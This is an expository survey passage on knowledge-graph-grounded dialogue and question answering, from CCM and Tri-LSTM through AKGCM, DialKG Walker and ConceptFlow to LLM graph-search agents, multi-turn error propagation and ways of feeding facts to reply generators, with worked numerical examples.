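CCM came first on every measure, but its lead over CopyNet in perplexity was small. CopyNet's perplexity was 6.75 points lower than Seq2Seq's, and CCM's was 7.84 points lower. Being able to copy a word from a triple seems to matter much more for predicting human replies than treating the triples as a connected graph. The human judgements are better evidence for CCM's design, since judges preferred it to CopyNet about 60% of the time. But the judges often disagreed, and at least five of the seven gave the same verdict on appropriateness for only 60.2% of pairs.

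The choice of data helped CCM far more than the concept rule had helped Tri-LSTM. Zhou and colleagues started with 10 million Reddit exchanges and discarded every one in which no triple linked a word in the message to a word in the reply. In each of the remaining 3.4 million or so, the person's reply therefore contained a word that the graph could supply. Ordinary conversation often lacks such a word, so the gains would probably be smaller there. Training also penalised CCM for choosing an ordinary word where the person had used a graph entity, which partly explains its high count of entities.

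CCM's advantage over Seq2Seq was largest when the message contained a word outside the 30,000-word vocabulary. Judges found CCM's reply more appropriate in 67.3% of comparisons for these messages, against 60.5% for messages made up of common words. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that knowledge helps most with rare concepts. But Seq2Seq could fail badly on messages with unknown words. Its answer to the question about being breakable contained the unknown-word marker twice. Current language models split rare words into smaller pieces and don't have this problem, so that part of the advantage no longer applies.

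CCM also dropped every ConceptNet triple with an item longer than one word, including the assertion that insomnia is a sleep problem. This left 120,850 triples.

### Maximum or attention

Attention can behave almost like a maximum, but the model has to learn scores that are far enough apart. In the earlier case of 150 assertions, where one scores 0.9 and the rest 0, softmax gives the good assertion a weight of only 0.016. The weighted score is about 0.015, hardly better than a plain average. If the model multiplies all the scores by ten before applying softmax, the weight rises to 0.98 and the weighted score to 0.88.

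Young and colleagues compared the two, using simpler models that ignored word order. Taking the maximum gave a recall@1 of 73.5%, and attention gave 72.1%. However, the comparison changed two things at once, because the reply determined which assertion had the maximum, whereas the message alone determined the attention weights. Attention weights based on the reply might have done just as well. CCM's results don't settle the question either, because CCM performed a different task on different data.

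In practice the choice followed from the task, because the maximum needs a finished reply to compare with the facts and attention doesn't. The maximum also takes a lot of computation when there are many candidate replies. The doctoral thesis *From Knowledge Augmentation to Multi-tasking* (Young, 2022) describes searching a pool of 200,000 replies. With 150 assertions per message, Tri-LSTM would have to score 30 million pairs of replies and assertions. But the maximum singles out one fact, which a designer can show to the user. Attention spreads its weight over many facts, and researchers dispute whether the weights explain a decision.

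### Better facts to score

Neither scoring method helps much if the lookup returns mostly irrelevant facts. In *ComFact*, Gao, Hwang and colleagues (2022) retrieved facts from the newer version of ATOMIC for conversations and stories, and had crowdworkers judge whether each one was relevant. Only about a quarter of the facts found by matching words were fully relevant. For example, matching on the phrase "good luck" returned the fact that good is used for destroying evil.

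Gao and colleagues then trained language models to read the conversation together with a fact and decide whether the fact was relevant. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of selected facts that are relevant with the share of relevant facts that are selected. On casual conversations, keeping every retrieved fact scored 0.348, the best trained model scored 0.717 and people scored 0.921. They also used a trained model to filter the facts supplied to an existing system for empathetic replies. The system's scores improved by 9.8% on average, though perplexity did not change noticeably.

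That system generated its facts with COMET, a language model trained on commonsense triples, rather than looking them up. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) still takes this approach, generating inferences from both the conversation and a description of the speaker's situation. Facts generated this way also need filtering.

Large language models can work without triples. Estecha-Garitagoitia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 definitions of 12 ATOMIC relations, such as what a person wants or how they would react, and asked for a reply reflecting each one. When GPT-4 then had to identify the relation behind its own replies, its first choice was right only 24% of the time, compared with the 8% expected from guessing. This suggests that a definition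 gives a designer only loose control over what knowledge a reply expresses.

### What replaced Tri-LSTM and CCM

Young acknowledged in 2022 that LSTMs could no longer compete with models such as GPT-3. He argued that outside knowledge still helped, but his examples were systems that consulted search engines and other tools rather than a commonsense graph. *CADGE* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept graph attention but converted the graph into text and processed it together with the conversation. When a designer puts triples in a language model's prompt, the model's own attention replaces CCM's special-purpose layers, and a separate scorer only has to choose which triples to include.

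*Simple Is Effective* (Li, Miao and Li, 2024) presents a scorer of this kind for question answering. It resembles Tri-LSTM but keeps the best K triples instead of one. A small network takes vectors for the question, the triple's two items and its relation, and numbers describing how far the items are from the entities named in the question, and outputs the probability that the triple is relevant. The designer can set K to suit the language model, since a stronger model can use a longer list. Because the vectors for items and relations don't depend on the question, the system can calculate them in advance. A network that read the question and triple together might judge relevance better, but it would have to process every triple again for each question.

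Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *LSP-RAG*, accept that extra computation but limit it by using a small language model. The model reads the question and triple together and produces several scores, which the system combines using softmax weights. At each step outwards from the question's entities, the system keeps the best triples and carries a summary of the previous step into the next round of scoring. The summary is meant to save triples that look useless in isolation, since even a vague relation such as "related to" may link an earlier fact to the answer.

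Liu, Min and colleagues also warn that irrelevant triples can build up and mislead the language model. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, found little sign of this. He gave six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompts with 50 triples each. As long as the triples needed for the answer were present, replacing others with unrelated triples changed F1 by only 0.003, even when the unrelated triples made up about half the prompt. The order of the triples made no measurable difference either. Replacing all the triples cut F1 from 0.627 to 0.231.

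For models like these, then, the most important thing is that a scorer doesn't miss the necessary fact. Tri-LSTM had to find the one good assertion among 150, but a scorer today can pass 50 triples to the language model and let it choose which to use. But Canedo's questions had definite answers, which made it clear what the model should ignore. A remark about a film has many acceptable replies, and an unneeded triple about the film's budget could still lead the model to change the subject.

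## Following paths through the graph to decide what to say

Tri-LSTM and CCM retrieve only what is one edge away from the message, so a mention of *The Paper Lighthouse* would lead them to its director, Mirela Tannock, but not to the review of her other film, which is three edges away. Retrieving everything within three edges would include the review, but AKGCM's Wikipedia graph has about nine triples per vertex, so three steps could lead to more than 700 vertices. A system that picks one edge at a time compares only about nine options at each step, or 27 in all, but one bad choice can take it away from the right sentence.

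### How AKGCM moves through the graph

To select knowledge for AKGCM, Liu and colleagues adapted MINERVA, an earlier program in which an agent answers questions by walking through a graph. The agent starts at the vertex whose text most resembles the message and makes a fixed number of moves, T. The vertex where it finishes supplies the knowledge for the reply.

At step t the state is (vₜ, v₀, X, v\*), where vₜ is the agent's current vertex, v₀ is the starting vertex, X is the message and v\* is the correct vertex. The agent sees all of these except v\*. It can follow any edge out of the current vertex or stay put. After T moves it receives a reward of 1 if it is at the correct vertex and 0 otherwise.

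The option of staying put matters because T is fixed. If T is 3 and the user asks who directed *The Paper Lighthouse*, the agent can reach Tannock in one move and spend the other two staying there. Without that option, it would have to move away from the right answer.

At each step the agent's policy gives every available move a probability:

P(move) = softmax(αH + βM + γR)

H, M and R are scores for the move, and α, β and γ set how much each one counts.

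H is the path-history score. An LSTM summarises the edges and vertices the agent has passed through, and a small network combines this summary with the current vertex and the message. The system then compares the result with the label and destination of each edge.

M measures how well the destination matches the message, using a learned grid of weights like the one in Tri-LSTM.

R is the reading-comprehension score. The system joins the text of all possible destinations into one document, and BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model, picks out the span that best answers the message. Each destination's score is the ROUGE-L overlap between its text and that span.

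MINERVA used only the path history and represented each vertex as a single vector. A single vector is enough for a name, but it loses much of the detail in a sentence. Liu and colleagues added M and R because most vertices in their film graph hold sentences.

Suppose a user asks what else the director of *The Paper Lighthouse* has made, and whether it is any good. The agent moves from *The Paper Lighthouse* to Tannock and then to *Nine Winters*. Since T is 3, it has one move left. If the graph also contains the triple (*Nine Winters*, genre, drama), the agent has three options. BiDAF reads the text of all three and picks out "nobody in my cinema moved". The review sentence contains all of those words in order, so its reading-comprehension score is 1. The other scores below are invented, and α, β and γ are all 1.

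| Move | Path history | Message match | Reading comprehension | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow has_review to the review sentence | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.56 |
| Stay at *Nine Winters* | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.31 |
| Follow genre to drama | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

The softmax exponentiates the totals, giving 6.69, 3.67 and 1.65, which add up to 12.00, so the review's probability is 6.69 ÷ 12.00, or 0.56. Without the reading-comprehension score, the review's total would fall to 0.9, and staying at the film's title would become the most probable move, at 0.47.

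Liu and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which lets it try many walks and adjusts the policy according to the reward. During training, the agent picks moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, so in the example it would try the drama vertex about one time in seven. When a walk ends at the correct vertex, training makes the moves in that walk more probable. The only feedback is the final reward of 1 or 0, so a failed walk doesn't show which move was wrong.

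The training data identify the correct vertex for each message but not the path to it. If Tannock had also acted in both films, a path along the acting edges would receive the same reward as one along the directing edges, even though the user asked about the director. This is one reason to test path explanations.

The reward also counts only one reply to each message as correct. In the conversation about *Monsters University*, the person had replied with the comment about seeing the film a second and possibly a third time. Another comment in the background text, which praised the film's climax as worth the price of a ticket, would also have been a reasonable reply. An agent that chose it would get 0, the same as for an irrelevant comment.

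AKGCM also scores only the next vertex. When the agent is at Tannock, it can compare the message with the title *Nine Winters* but not with the review one edge further on. It has to learn from training that edges to films tend to lead towards opinions about them.

### What the walk added

BiDAF+G, the strongest competing system in the study, used the BiDAF reading-comprehension model without a graph. AKGCM also contains BiDAF, and both systems used the same design of reply generator, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of what the walk through the graph adds. A variant, AKGCM-5, passes the five best texts to the generator instead of one.

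| System | Films: Hit@1 | Films: BLEU-4 | Films: ROUGE-L | Wikipedia: Hit@1 | Wikipedia: BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF+G | 40.80 | 32.45 | 36.95 | 17.40 | 6.48 |
| AKGCM | 42.04 | 30.84 | 34.72 | 18.24 | 5.52 |
| AKGCM-5 | 42.04 | 13.29 | 21.22 | 18.24 | 6.94 |

On the film conversations, AKGCM found the right knowledge for about 54 more of the 4,318 test messages than BiDAF+G did. On the Wikipedia conversations, the difference was about 9 messages out of 1,043. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and Liu and colleagues reported no significance test. AKGCM's film replies were also less similar to the reference replies than BiDAF+G's were, as measured by both BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L.

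Human judges slightly favoured AKGCM over BiDAF+G. Five raters compared the two systems' replies to each of 200 film messages. They judged the replies equally appropriate in 83% of the pairs, preferred AKGCM in 13% and preferred BiDAF+G in 4%. The results for informativeness were similar, at 79%, 14% and 7%. The preference is statistically significant, but for appropriateness it amounts to about 26 messages against 8.

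The raters' preference was much stronger on the Wikipedia conversations, where they found AKGCM's replies more appropriate in 35% of pairs and BiDAF+G's in 4%. However, Liu and colleagues used AKGCM-5 for this comparison. AKGCM-5 had five texts to draw on when generating a reply, while BiDAF+G had a single passage, so the preference may not be due to the graph walk.

The walk could also add little on the film data because each conversation was about one film and came with its own background text, so a reading-comprehension model could search everything relevant directly. A walk should help more when the right sentence belongs to a different film from the one the user mentioned, as in the Tannock example.

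### OpenDialKG: conversations with their paths marked

Liu and colleagues had to let their agent discover its own paths, while Moon and colleagues collected conversations in which people marked the paths themselves. Their dataset, OpenDialKG, contains 15,673 dialogues and 91,209 turns, each linked to paths in a part of Freebase with about 1.2 million triples, 100,813 entities and 1,358 relations.

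Two crowdworkers took part in each dialogue. One received an entity, such as a film, and started a conversation about it. The other saw a list of facts one or two edges away from that entity, chose those that seemed most natural to bring up, and used them to write a reply. The list was then updated to include facts about any new entities in the reply, and the first person chose from it. Conversations lasted six messages on average.

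In the 6,429 dialogues about films and the 5,891 about books, one person acted as an assistant making recommendations. In the 2,495 about sport and the 858 about music, the two people just chatted.

With this method, people recorded the connection as they made it, so nobody had to guess afterwards why a speaker moved from one book to another. However, the participants could choose only from facts in the graph, so every change of topic in the data follows an edge. In ordinary conversation, people also change the subject because of something that happened to them that day, which Freebase would not contain. A model can therefore do well on OpenDialKG and still have trouble with such conversations.

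### DialKG Walker: choosing relations as well as entities

DialKG Walker learns from these marked paths to predict which entity the next turn should mention. It reads the entities in the current turn, the sentence around them and the earlier turns, and combines them into one vector, x. Then it moves outwards through the graph. At each step it calculates a weight between 0 and 1 for every relation:

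αₜ = σ(W₁hₜ₋₁ + W₂x)

Here hₜ₋₁ summarises the walk so far, and W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. This relation attention gives a high weight to the relations that seem worth following. The model adds up the relations' vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and uses the total to update the summary to hₜ. It then scores each neighbouring entity as

score = hₜ · e + (Σₖ αₜ,ₖrₖ) · r

where e is the neighbour's vector, r is the vector of the relation leading to it, and the sum covers all the relations in the graph. The dot product (·) multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so it is larger when they point in similar directions.

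For example, suppose the walk has reached Tannock, and the user wants to see another of her films. One edge leads to *Nine Winters* through the relation directed, and another leads to Bergen through born_in. Suppose the embedding score, hₜ · e, is 0.4 for the film and 0.5 for the city, while the relation score is 0.9 for directed and 0.1 for born_in. The film has the higher total, 1.3 to 0.6, because directed is the relation that fits the request, even though the city's vector was a slightly better match.

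Relations are also easier to learn about than entities, because a relation such as "written by" occurs in many dialogues, while most of the 100,813 entities occur in few or none. The embedding score helps with these rare entities because the model predicts a vector and looks for entities near it. A standard output layer would need separate weights for each entity and would learn nothing useful about one that never appeared in training.

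To train the model, Moon and colleagues compared the correct entity, y, with random wrong ones, w. The penalty for each wrong entity is

max(0, w · y − f · (y − w))

where f is the vector that the model predicts. The penalty is zero only if f matches the correct entity better than the wrong one by at least w · y, the similarity between the two entities. If f · y is 0.8, f · w is 0.6 and w · y is 0.3, the lead of 0.2 falls short of the required 0.3, and the penalty is 0.1. Similar penalties apply to the entities and relations at each step, so the model also learns to follow the paths that people marked.

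Moon and colleagues compared DialKG Walker with several other systems on all four subjects. One was a sequence model that took the same inputs as DialKG Walker and predicted the path as a string of entities, with its own embedding layer. Another was Tri-LSTM, which they adapted to choose facts instead of replies.

| System | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-LSTM, adapted | 3.2% | 22.6% | 56.2% |
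| Sequence model | 3.1% | 29.7% | 60.2% |
| DialKG Walker, starting entities only | 10.7% | 32.0% | 57.4% |
| DialKG Walker, full version | 13.2% | 35.3% | 62.2% |

The full version put the right entity first about four times as often as the sequence model, but at k = 25 the two were only two percentage points apart. The sequence model evidently found the right neighbourhood but ranked the candidates in it poorly.

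The version that received only the starting entities, and none of the conversation, still reached 10.7%, so most of the advantage came from learning which relations people usually follow from a given entity. Including the current sentence and the earlier turns added 2.5 points.

A recall@1 of 13.2% also understates how often the model's choice was reasonable. In one test dialogue, a user said that *Vanishing Girls* was one of their favourite books. The human reply moved from the book to its author, Lauren Oliver, and then to her novel *Requiem*. DialKG Walker followed the same two relations but ended at another of her books, *Annabel*, which counted as an error. Tri-LSTM chose the year 2015, which was a much worse answer but received the same score.

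To allow for this, Moon and colleagues showed raters 250 partial dialogues with the best two paths from each of four systems, and asked them to pick the three best ways to continue. The raters' first choice was a path from DialKG Walker in 38.6% of cases, from the sequence model in 31.5% and from Tri-LSTM in 30.8%. The percentages overlap because systems sometimes proposed the same path. DialKG Walker was still ahead, but by a much smaller margin than on recall@1.

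### ConceptFlow: two steps without a single path

AKGCM and DialKG Walker each select one vertex or entity to use. *Grounded Conversation Generation as Guided Traverses in Commonsense Knowledge Graphs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents ConceptFlow, which instead spreads attention over all the concepts within two edges of the message and generates its own reply. In the paper's example, a conversation about "chat" and "future" moves to the neighbouring concept "talk" and then to the more distant "dream".

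ConceptFlow divides the concepts into a central graph, which holds the concepts in the message and their neighbours, and an outer graph, which holds concepts two edges away from those in the message. It processes the central graph with a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates the vector for each vertex using the vectors of its neighbours. It processes the outer graph with attention similar to CCM's. Before writing each word, it chooses whether to use an ordinary word, a central concept or an outer concept.

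Two steps through ConceptNet bring in a lot of noise, so Zhang and colleagues trained a preliminary model on a tenth of the data and used its attention weights to keep only the best 100 outer concepts for each conversation.

ConceptFlow reached a perplexity of 29.90 on Reddit conversations, against 42.91 for CCM. Human judges gave its replies an average of 2.69 for appropriateness, compared with 1.80 for CCM, 2.10 for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 2.90 for people. It was further behind people on informativeness, at 2.19 against 3.11. The GPT-2 model had 124 million parameters, about 3.5 times as many as ConceptFlow but very few by current standards, so the result is little evidence of whether a modern language model needs such a graph.

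The data came from the same filtered collection as CCM's, which favours systems that use a graph. ConceptFlow also blends many concepts at once, so it produces no single path to show a user.

### Language models that search step by step

A designer can now have a language model choose the path through the graph. The model receives a question and one or more starting entities, and can call a search tool that returns the triples attached to an entity. Based on the results, it either searches again from one of the new entities or stops and answers. The loop resembles AKGCM's series of moves, but the model processes the triples as text and has access to the results of all its earlier searches.

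In *Search-on-Graph-R1*, Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, to do this with Freebase. For a question about the capital of the state whose major export is apple trees, the search goes from Apple Tree through an intermediate vertex to Washington, and then to Olympia. The search tool accepts several entities in one call, because small models that had to search them one by one often skipped some and missed the answer.

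Sun, Hao and colleagues first had a much larger model, the teacher, carry out real searches to answer the training questions. Each question came with a formal database query that gives the correct answer, and the teacher used this query as a guide. They kept the searches that led to the right answer and trained the small model to imitate them, without giving it the queries.

They then applied reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training favours attempts that earn more than the average for that question. The reward is

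reward = g × c × max(0.3, 1 − 0.05 × max(0, n − N))

where g is 1 if the model made at least one search and gave its answer in the right format, c is 1 if the answer is exactly correct, and both are otherwise 0. The last factor penalises slow searches. The number of tool calls is n, and N is how many the model can make without penalty. If N is 5, a correct answer earns 1 after five calls and 0.9 after seven. A wrong answer always earns 0, so the model can't gain by giving up early.

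The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions about Freebase. Search-on-Graph uses the same kind of search with GPT-4o and no special training. Explore-on-Graph trains the same Llama model but puts a ready-made piece of the graph in its prompt, so it never searches.

| System | Language model | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result without a graph | Llama-3.1 8B | 62.2 | 42.0 | 28.8 |
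| Search-on-Graph | GPT-4o | 91.3 | 75.1 | 86.9 |
| Explore-on-Graph | Llama-3.1 8B | 92.8 | 82.6 | 92.1 |
| Search-on-Graph-R1 | Llama-3.1 8B | 91.7 | 88.7 | 90.0 |

Training let a small model match or beat a much larger one at searching. Its biggest lead was on CWQ, whose questions need the longest searches. But Explore-on-Graph did slightly better on the other two datasets, so step-by-step search does not always beat choosing the right triples in advance.

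Imitating the teacher accounted for most of the improvement. On CWQ, the untrained model with the search tool answered about a third of the questions correctly. Imitation raised this to about 86%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 88.7%. Reinforcement learning without imitation reached only 63.0%. When added after imitation, reinforcement learning helped more with fewer training questions, adding 7.8 points with 2,700 but only 2.4 with 8,700. It also shortened the searches slightly, from 4.98 to 4.80 calls per correct answer on CWQ.

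The reward requires at least one search, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer comes from the graph. A model could search once and then answer from memory. This is plausible because Llama could already answer 62.2% of the WebQSP questions without a graph.

### Looking ahead before dropping a branch

Many systems that use a language model to search a graph keep only the most promising branches at each step. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight-over-Graph*, argue that this often discards the right branch too early. In their example, the question is which song by a certain singer won a certain award. All the songs look equally relevant at the first step, because the award only appears one edge later. If the system drops the winning song, it can't recover it at a later step. AKGCM has the same problem when it must choose among a director's films before it can compare their reviews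 with the message.

Before Foresight-over-Graph selects triples for the language model, a small scoring model explores up to three edges from the starting entities and removes only triples that are clearly irrelevant. It then passes information inwards from the distant vertices, so the song connected to the award gains a higher score than the others. The language model reads only the triples with the highest new scores. It saves the useful ones, proposes an answer and writes new sub-questions to guide another round if necessary. A triple with a low score in one round can return in a later one, unless the language model has explicitly rejected it.

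With GPT-4, the system's output contained a correct answer for 87.44% of the CWQ questions, compared with 75.00% for Plan-on-Graph, an earlier system that also used GPT-4. Removing the inward flow of information from a GPT-4o version lowered the figure from 87.03% to 78.61%, which supports the argument for looking ahead. On the easier WebQSP questions, the gain over the best earlier system was small, from 90.70% to 91.31%.

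Looking ahead also reduces calls to the language model, because the small scorer does most of the exploring. Foresight-over-Graph needed 2.8 calls per CWQ question, compared with 13.3 for Plan-on-Graph and 22.6 for Think-on-Graph, which uses the language model to judge several branches at every step.

### From single questions to conversations

Search-on-Graph-R1 and Foresight-over-Graph were both tested on single, self-contained questions. Sun, Hao and colleagues also supplied the correct starting entities, and they expect accuracy to fall when the model must identify them itself. This is often the hardest part in conversation, since a message such as "Is it any good?" names nothing in the graph. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about search agents more generally, and uses reinforcement learning to train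 one that considers earlier turns.

The training method may also be hard to transfer, because the teacher in Search-on-Graph-R1 relied on a formal query for every question, and casual remarks don't come with one. The paths that people marked in OpenDialKG might serve as a substitute, though each is only one of many acceptable continuations.

*SEAL* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) answers conversational questions by writing queries instead of walking along edges. To count the films Tannock has directed, SEAL would first have a language model draft a core expression, (JOIN directed_by Tannock), which stands for all the films she directed. An agent would then check the expression's form and match its names to entries in the graph. Finally, SEAL would fit the expression into a template for counting questions, giving (COUNT (JOIN directed_by Tannock)), and run the query. It also stores information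 from earlier turns and past successes to help with references such as "she" or "that film". SEAL outperformed earlier systems on SPICE, a collection of conversational questions about a graph.

Capozzi and Helbing (2026), in *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, ran a small test of a step-by-step agent in conversation. The agent uses tools to look up companies, explore their connections and trace their histories in a graph of Swiss business records. Over 10 scripted conversations with 36 turns, its answers scored 0.760 out of 1 for correctness, compared with 0.344 for a system that searched the original records by text similarity. Both systems had the full conversation history. The result favours the graph, but Capozzi and Helbing wrote the conversations themselves and used GPT-5 to score the answers.

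### When a mistake carries into later turns

Linking to the wrong entity does more damage in a conversation than in a single question. Take the two films called *Nine Winters* again. A user who has just seen Tannock's asks what else its director has made. The system links the title to the other film and names a thriller by that film's director. The user, who doesn't know Tannock's work, asks whether the thriller is any good, and then whether it has a sequel. The system may follow the correct edges for both questions, but its answers are useless because they concern the wrong director's work. Someone who inspected only the last path would not find the error.

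Capozzi and Helbing observed this in their conversations. Their agent once treated a company in liquidation as a separate business connected to the original, when it was the same company with a new legal status. In the next turn, this error led it to overstate the number of connected companies. In another conversation, it gave the address of a new branch instead of the headquarters, which spoiled later answers that depended on the location.

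*CYPHERTURN* (2026) measures the effect on a larger scale. It has 721 conversations with 5,927 turns about seven invented graphs, and nearly every question after the first depends on the previous answer. The models write database queries instead of walking through the graph, but they also have to carry entities from turn to turn. In one version of the test, each model receives the correct questions and answers from all earlier turns, while in the other it has to rely on its own.

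When given the correct history, leading models that had failed one turn also failed the next a median of 47% of the time. When they worked from their own history, the median was 77%. Errors carried over from earlier turns don't account for the whole difference, because in the second version the models also had to discover the graph's structure themselves, and they failed more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, failed 71% of the turns that followed a failure, but it also failed 60% of all turns.

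The results by position in the conversation are more convincing. When the models had the correct history, accuracy stayed steady over the first ten turns, so the later questions were no harder. When the history contained their own answers instead, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and ERNIE-5.0 answered 36% to 51% of second turns correctly but almost no tenth turns. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite levelled off. All of these models are now behind the best available, and newer ones may recover better.

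A query is scored as correct only if it returns exactly the expected rows and column names. This strictness helps explain why even Claude Opus 4.7, with the correct history, got every turn right in only 33 of the 721 conversations. It matters less for the comparison between early and late turns, because both were scored by the same rule.

Language models also commonly carry errors forward when they aren't using a graph. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) used GPT-4o to examine general conversations in which a model's final answer was wrong, and traced 70–90% of the errors to the model's earlier responses.

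The scores for AKGCM and DialKG Walker don't measure this kind of error. Both studies tested each turn with the earlier turns as people had written them, much as *CYPHERTURN* does when it supplies the correct history. AKGCM has some protection because it looks for a new starting vertex in every message, but this also leaves it with little information for finding one when a message says only "it" or "she". DialKG Walker can use the earlier turns to interpret the current one, but its own mistakes in those turns could then cause further errors.

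Giving a model more chances to search doesn't solve the problem. When *CYPHERTURN* raised the allowance from an average of three actions per turn to ten, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's accuracy stayed at 43%. The stronger models tended to use most of their actions to check which kinds of vertices and relations the graph contained, while the ones that collapsed mostly retried failed queries. This doesn't prove that checking the graph prevents errors, since the stronger models may simply be better at both checking the graph and avoiding errors. For the two films called *Nine Winters*, a more direct remedy is for the system to name the director of the film it has chosen, or to ask which film the user means, before it bases further answers on the wrong one.

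## Writing the reply and keeping it to the supplied facts

A system can find the right fact and still write a bad reply. The reply may leave the fact out, or include it but add a false claim. How often this happens depends partly on the form in which knowledge reaches the component that writes the reply.

### Copying words from the selected sentence

AKGCM's writer can copy words straight from the sentence at the end of the path. Liu and colleagues adapted it from a program for summarising documents. One network processes the selected sentence and another processes the user's message. Before each word, the writer combines the two results with a summary of the reply so far, and calculates the probability g that it should generate the next word rather than copy it. The probability of a particular word w is then

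P(w) = g × V(w) + (1 − g) × C(w)

where V(w) is the probability of generating w from the general vocabulary and C(w) is the probability of copying it from the input.

Suppose the selected sentence is the review of *Nine Winters*, and the reply so far is "You could try Nine". "Winters" is an unlikely next word in English, so V might be 0.001. But it follows "Nine" in the review, so C might be 0.9. If g is 0.1, the word's probability is 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.81.

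Copying is good at preserving names, which a small model would otherwise garble or replace with more common words. However, copied words keep their writer's point of view, so a system that copies "nobody in my cinema moved" implies that it has been to the cinema.

AKGCM's writer also receives only the last vertex of the path, which here is the review. The path passes through Mirela Tannock, but the review doesn't mention her, so the writer can't copy her name to explain why the reply mentions a second film.

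### Encoding the graph as vectors

A system can give the writer several connected facts at once by turning them into vectors. Kang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, prefer this to placing triples in front of the conversation as text. The language models they used are sensitive to word order, so the reply could change if the triples were shuffled or if one were reversed, with (*Nine Winters*, directed_by, Mirela Tannock) replacing (Mirela Tannock, directed, *Nine Winters*), even though the facts are the same. Long lists of triples also take more computation.

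Their system, SURGE, lists each entity once, in a fixed order, and puts the information about relations into the entities' vectors. The three triples in the invented film graph contain nine items but only four different entities, so the list is less than half as long. A graph neural network then adjusts each entity's usual word vector, f, according to its neighbours:

new vector = (1 + γ) × f + δ

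The network calculates γ and δ from the retrieved triples, and the multiplication is element by element. For example, if f is (0.5, −0.2), γ is (0.2, 0) and δ is (0, 0.3), the new vector is (0.6, 0.1). The language model therefore receives one vector for *Nine Winters* when the retrieved facts concern its director and a different one when they concern its genre.

Kang and colleagues also trained SURGE to match replies to facts, by making the vector for a set of facts more similar to the vector for the reply based on them and less similar to the vectors for other replies. They added this step because ordinary training uses only one correct reply per conversation, which does little to teach the model to change its reply when the facts change.

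CCM processes the graph and the conversation in separate networks. Tang and colleagues point out that the vectors produced this way have little in common, so the model may miss how a fact relates to the message. Their system, CADGE, avoids this by treating both the graph and the conversation as text.

It is also hard to tell whether the graph's structure is what improves the replies. The system in *G²* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) turns documents and dialogue into a graph of linked phrases and processes it alongside the ordinary text. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the collection that supplied AKGCM's Wikipedia conversations, the system raised one measure of agreement between replies and their source from about 20 to 36. But it did about as well when Yang and colleagues linked every phrase to every other, which removed the information about which phrases were related. The benefit may have come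 from grouping words into phrases, or from the extra network that processes the graph, rather than from the links.

In *The Graph Language*, Pirrò (2026) trains a separate component that converts a piece of a graph into vectors that a large language model can process without being retrained. The model receives a vector summarising the whole piece, vectors for the most relevant entities, and the question. Pirrò reports better results than earlier methods, especially on questions that need several steps. However, the system answers by picking an entity, not by writing a sentence, so these results don't show that the same vectors would keep a conversational reply accurate. The method also requires access to the model's internal vectors, which companies that offer models only through an online interface generally don't provide.

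### Writing the triples as text

Text works with any language model and needs no training. The prompt below presents the invented film facts as triples.

```
Answer the message in two or three sentences.
Use only the facts listed.

Message: I loved The Paper Lighthouse. What else has its
director made, and is it any good?

Facts:
(The Paper Lighthouse, directed_by, Mirela Tannock)
(Mirela Tannock, directed, Nine Winters)
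(Nine Winters, has_review, "Nine Winters ends in near
silence, and nobody in my cinema moved.")
```

A designer could instead convert the facts to ordinary prose:

```
Mirela Tannock directed The Paper Lighthouse. She also
directed Nine Winters. One viewer wrote: "Nine Winters ends
in near silence, and nobody in my cinema moved."
```

The prose version makes it clear that the last sentence is a viewer's opinion. In the first version, a model has to infer this from the label has_review. The prose version is also closer to the training data of a model trained mostly on prose. But the conversion can introduce errors, such as making Tannock the subject of a film instead of its director.

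*A Graph-to-Text Approach to Knowledge-Grounded Response Generation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a small test of giving language models facts as prose. People gave a robot a tour of an office and then talked with it about the tour. The system recorded the situation in a graph, which it could update as new information arrived, and put a written description of the graph in the prompts of GPT-4 and LLaMA. The study concluded that GPT-4 was probably better at giving factual replies when it received the information as prose.

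Kang and colleagues' argument against supplying facts as text is now weaker, because the order of the triples did not measurably affect the newer models in Canedo's tests. Text also lets a developer read exactly what the model received, which is harder with vectors. The main remaining problem is that the model can reply without using the text.

### Writing the knowledge first and the reply second

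K2R, short for Knowledge to Response, first finds the relevant information and then phrases it for the conversation. In *Reason first, then respond*, Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues (2021) observed that a system that retrieves documents and replies in one step has to do both at once. Such systems sometimes merged several documents into one false statement, or ignored the documents and gave a generic reply.

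In K2R, a knowledge model first writes what the reply should be based on, which may be a sentence or a short answer. A response model then writes the reply from this text and the conversation. For example, asked when the Dallas Cowboys last won a playoff game, the knowledge model wrote "2014" and the response model turned this into a full sentence. A developer can inspect the intermediate text, replace either model separately, or edit the text by hand to see whether the reply changes to match.

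The design doesn't require a graph, but a selected triple could replace the knowledge model's text. That text is a prediction and may be false, so a triple would be safer in one respect, because it comes from a store that someone can check.

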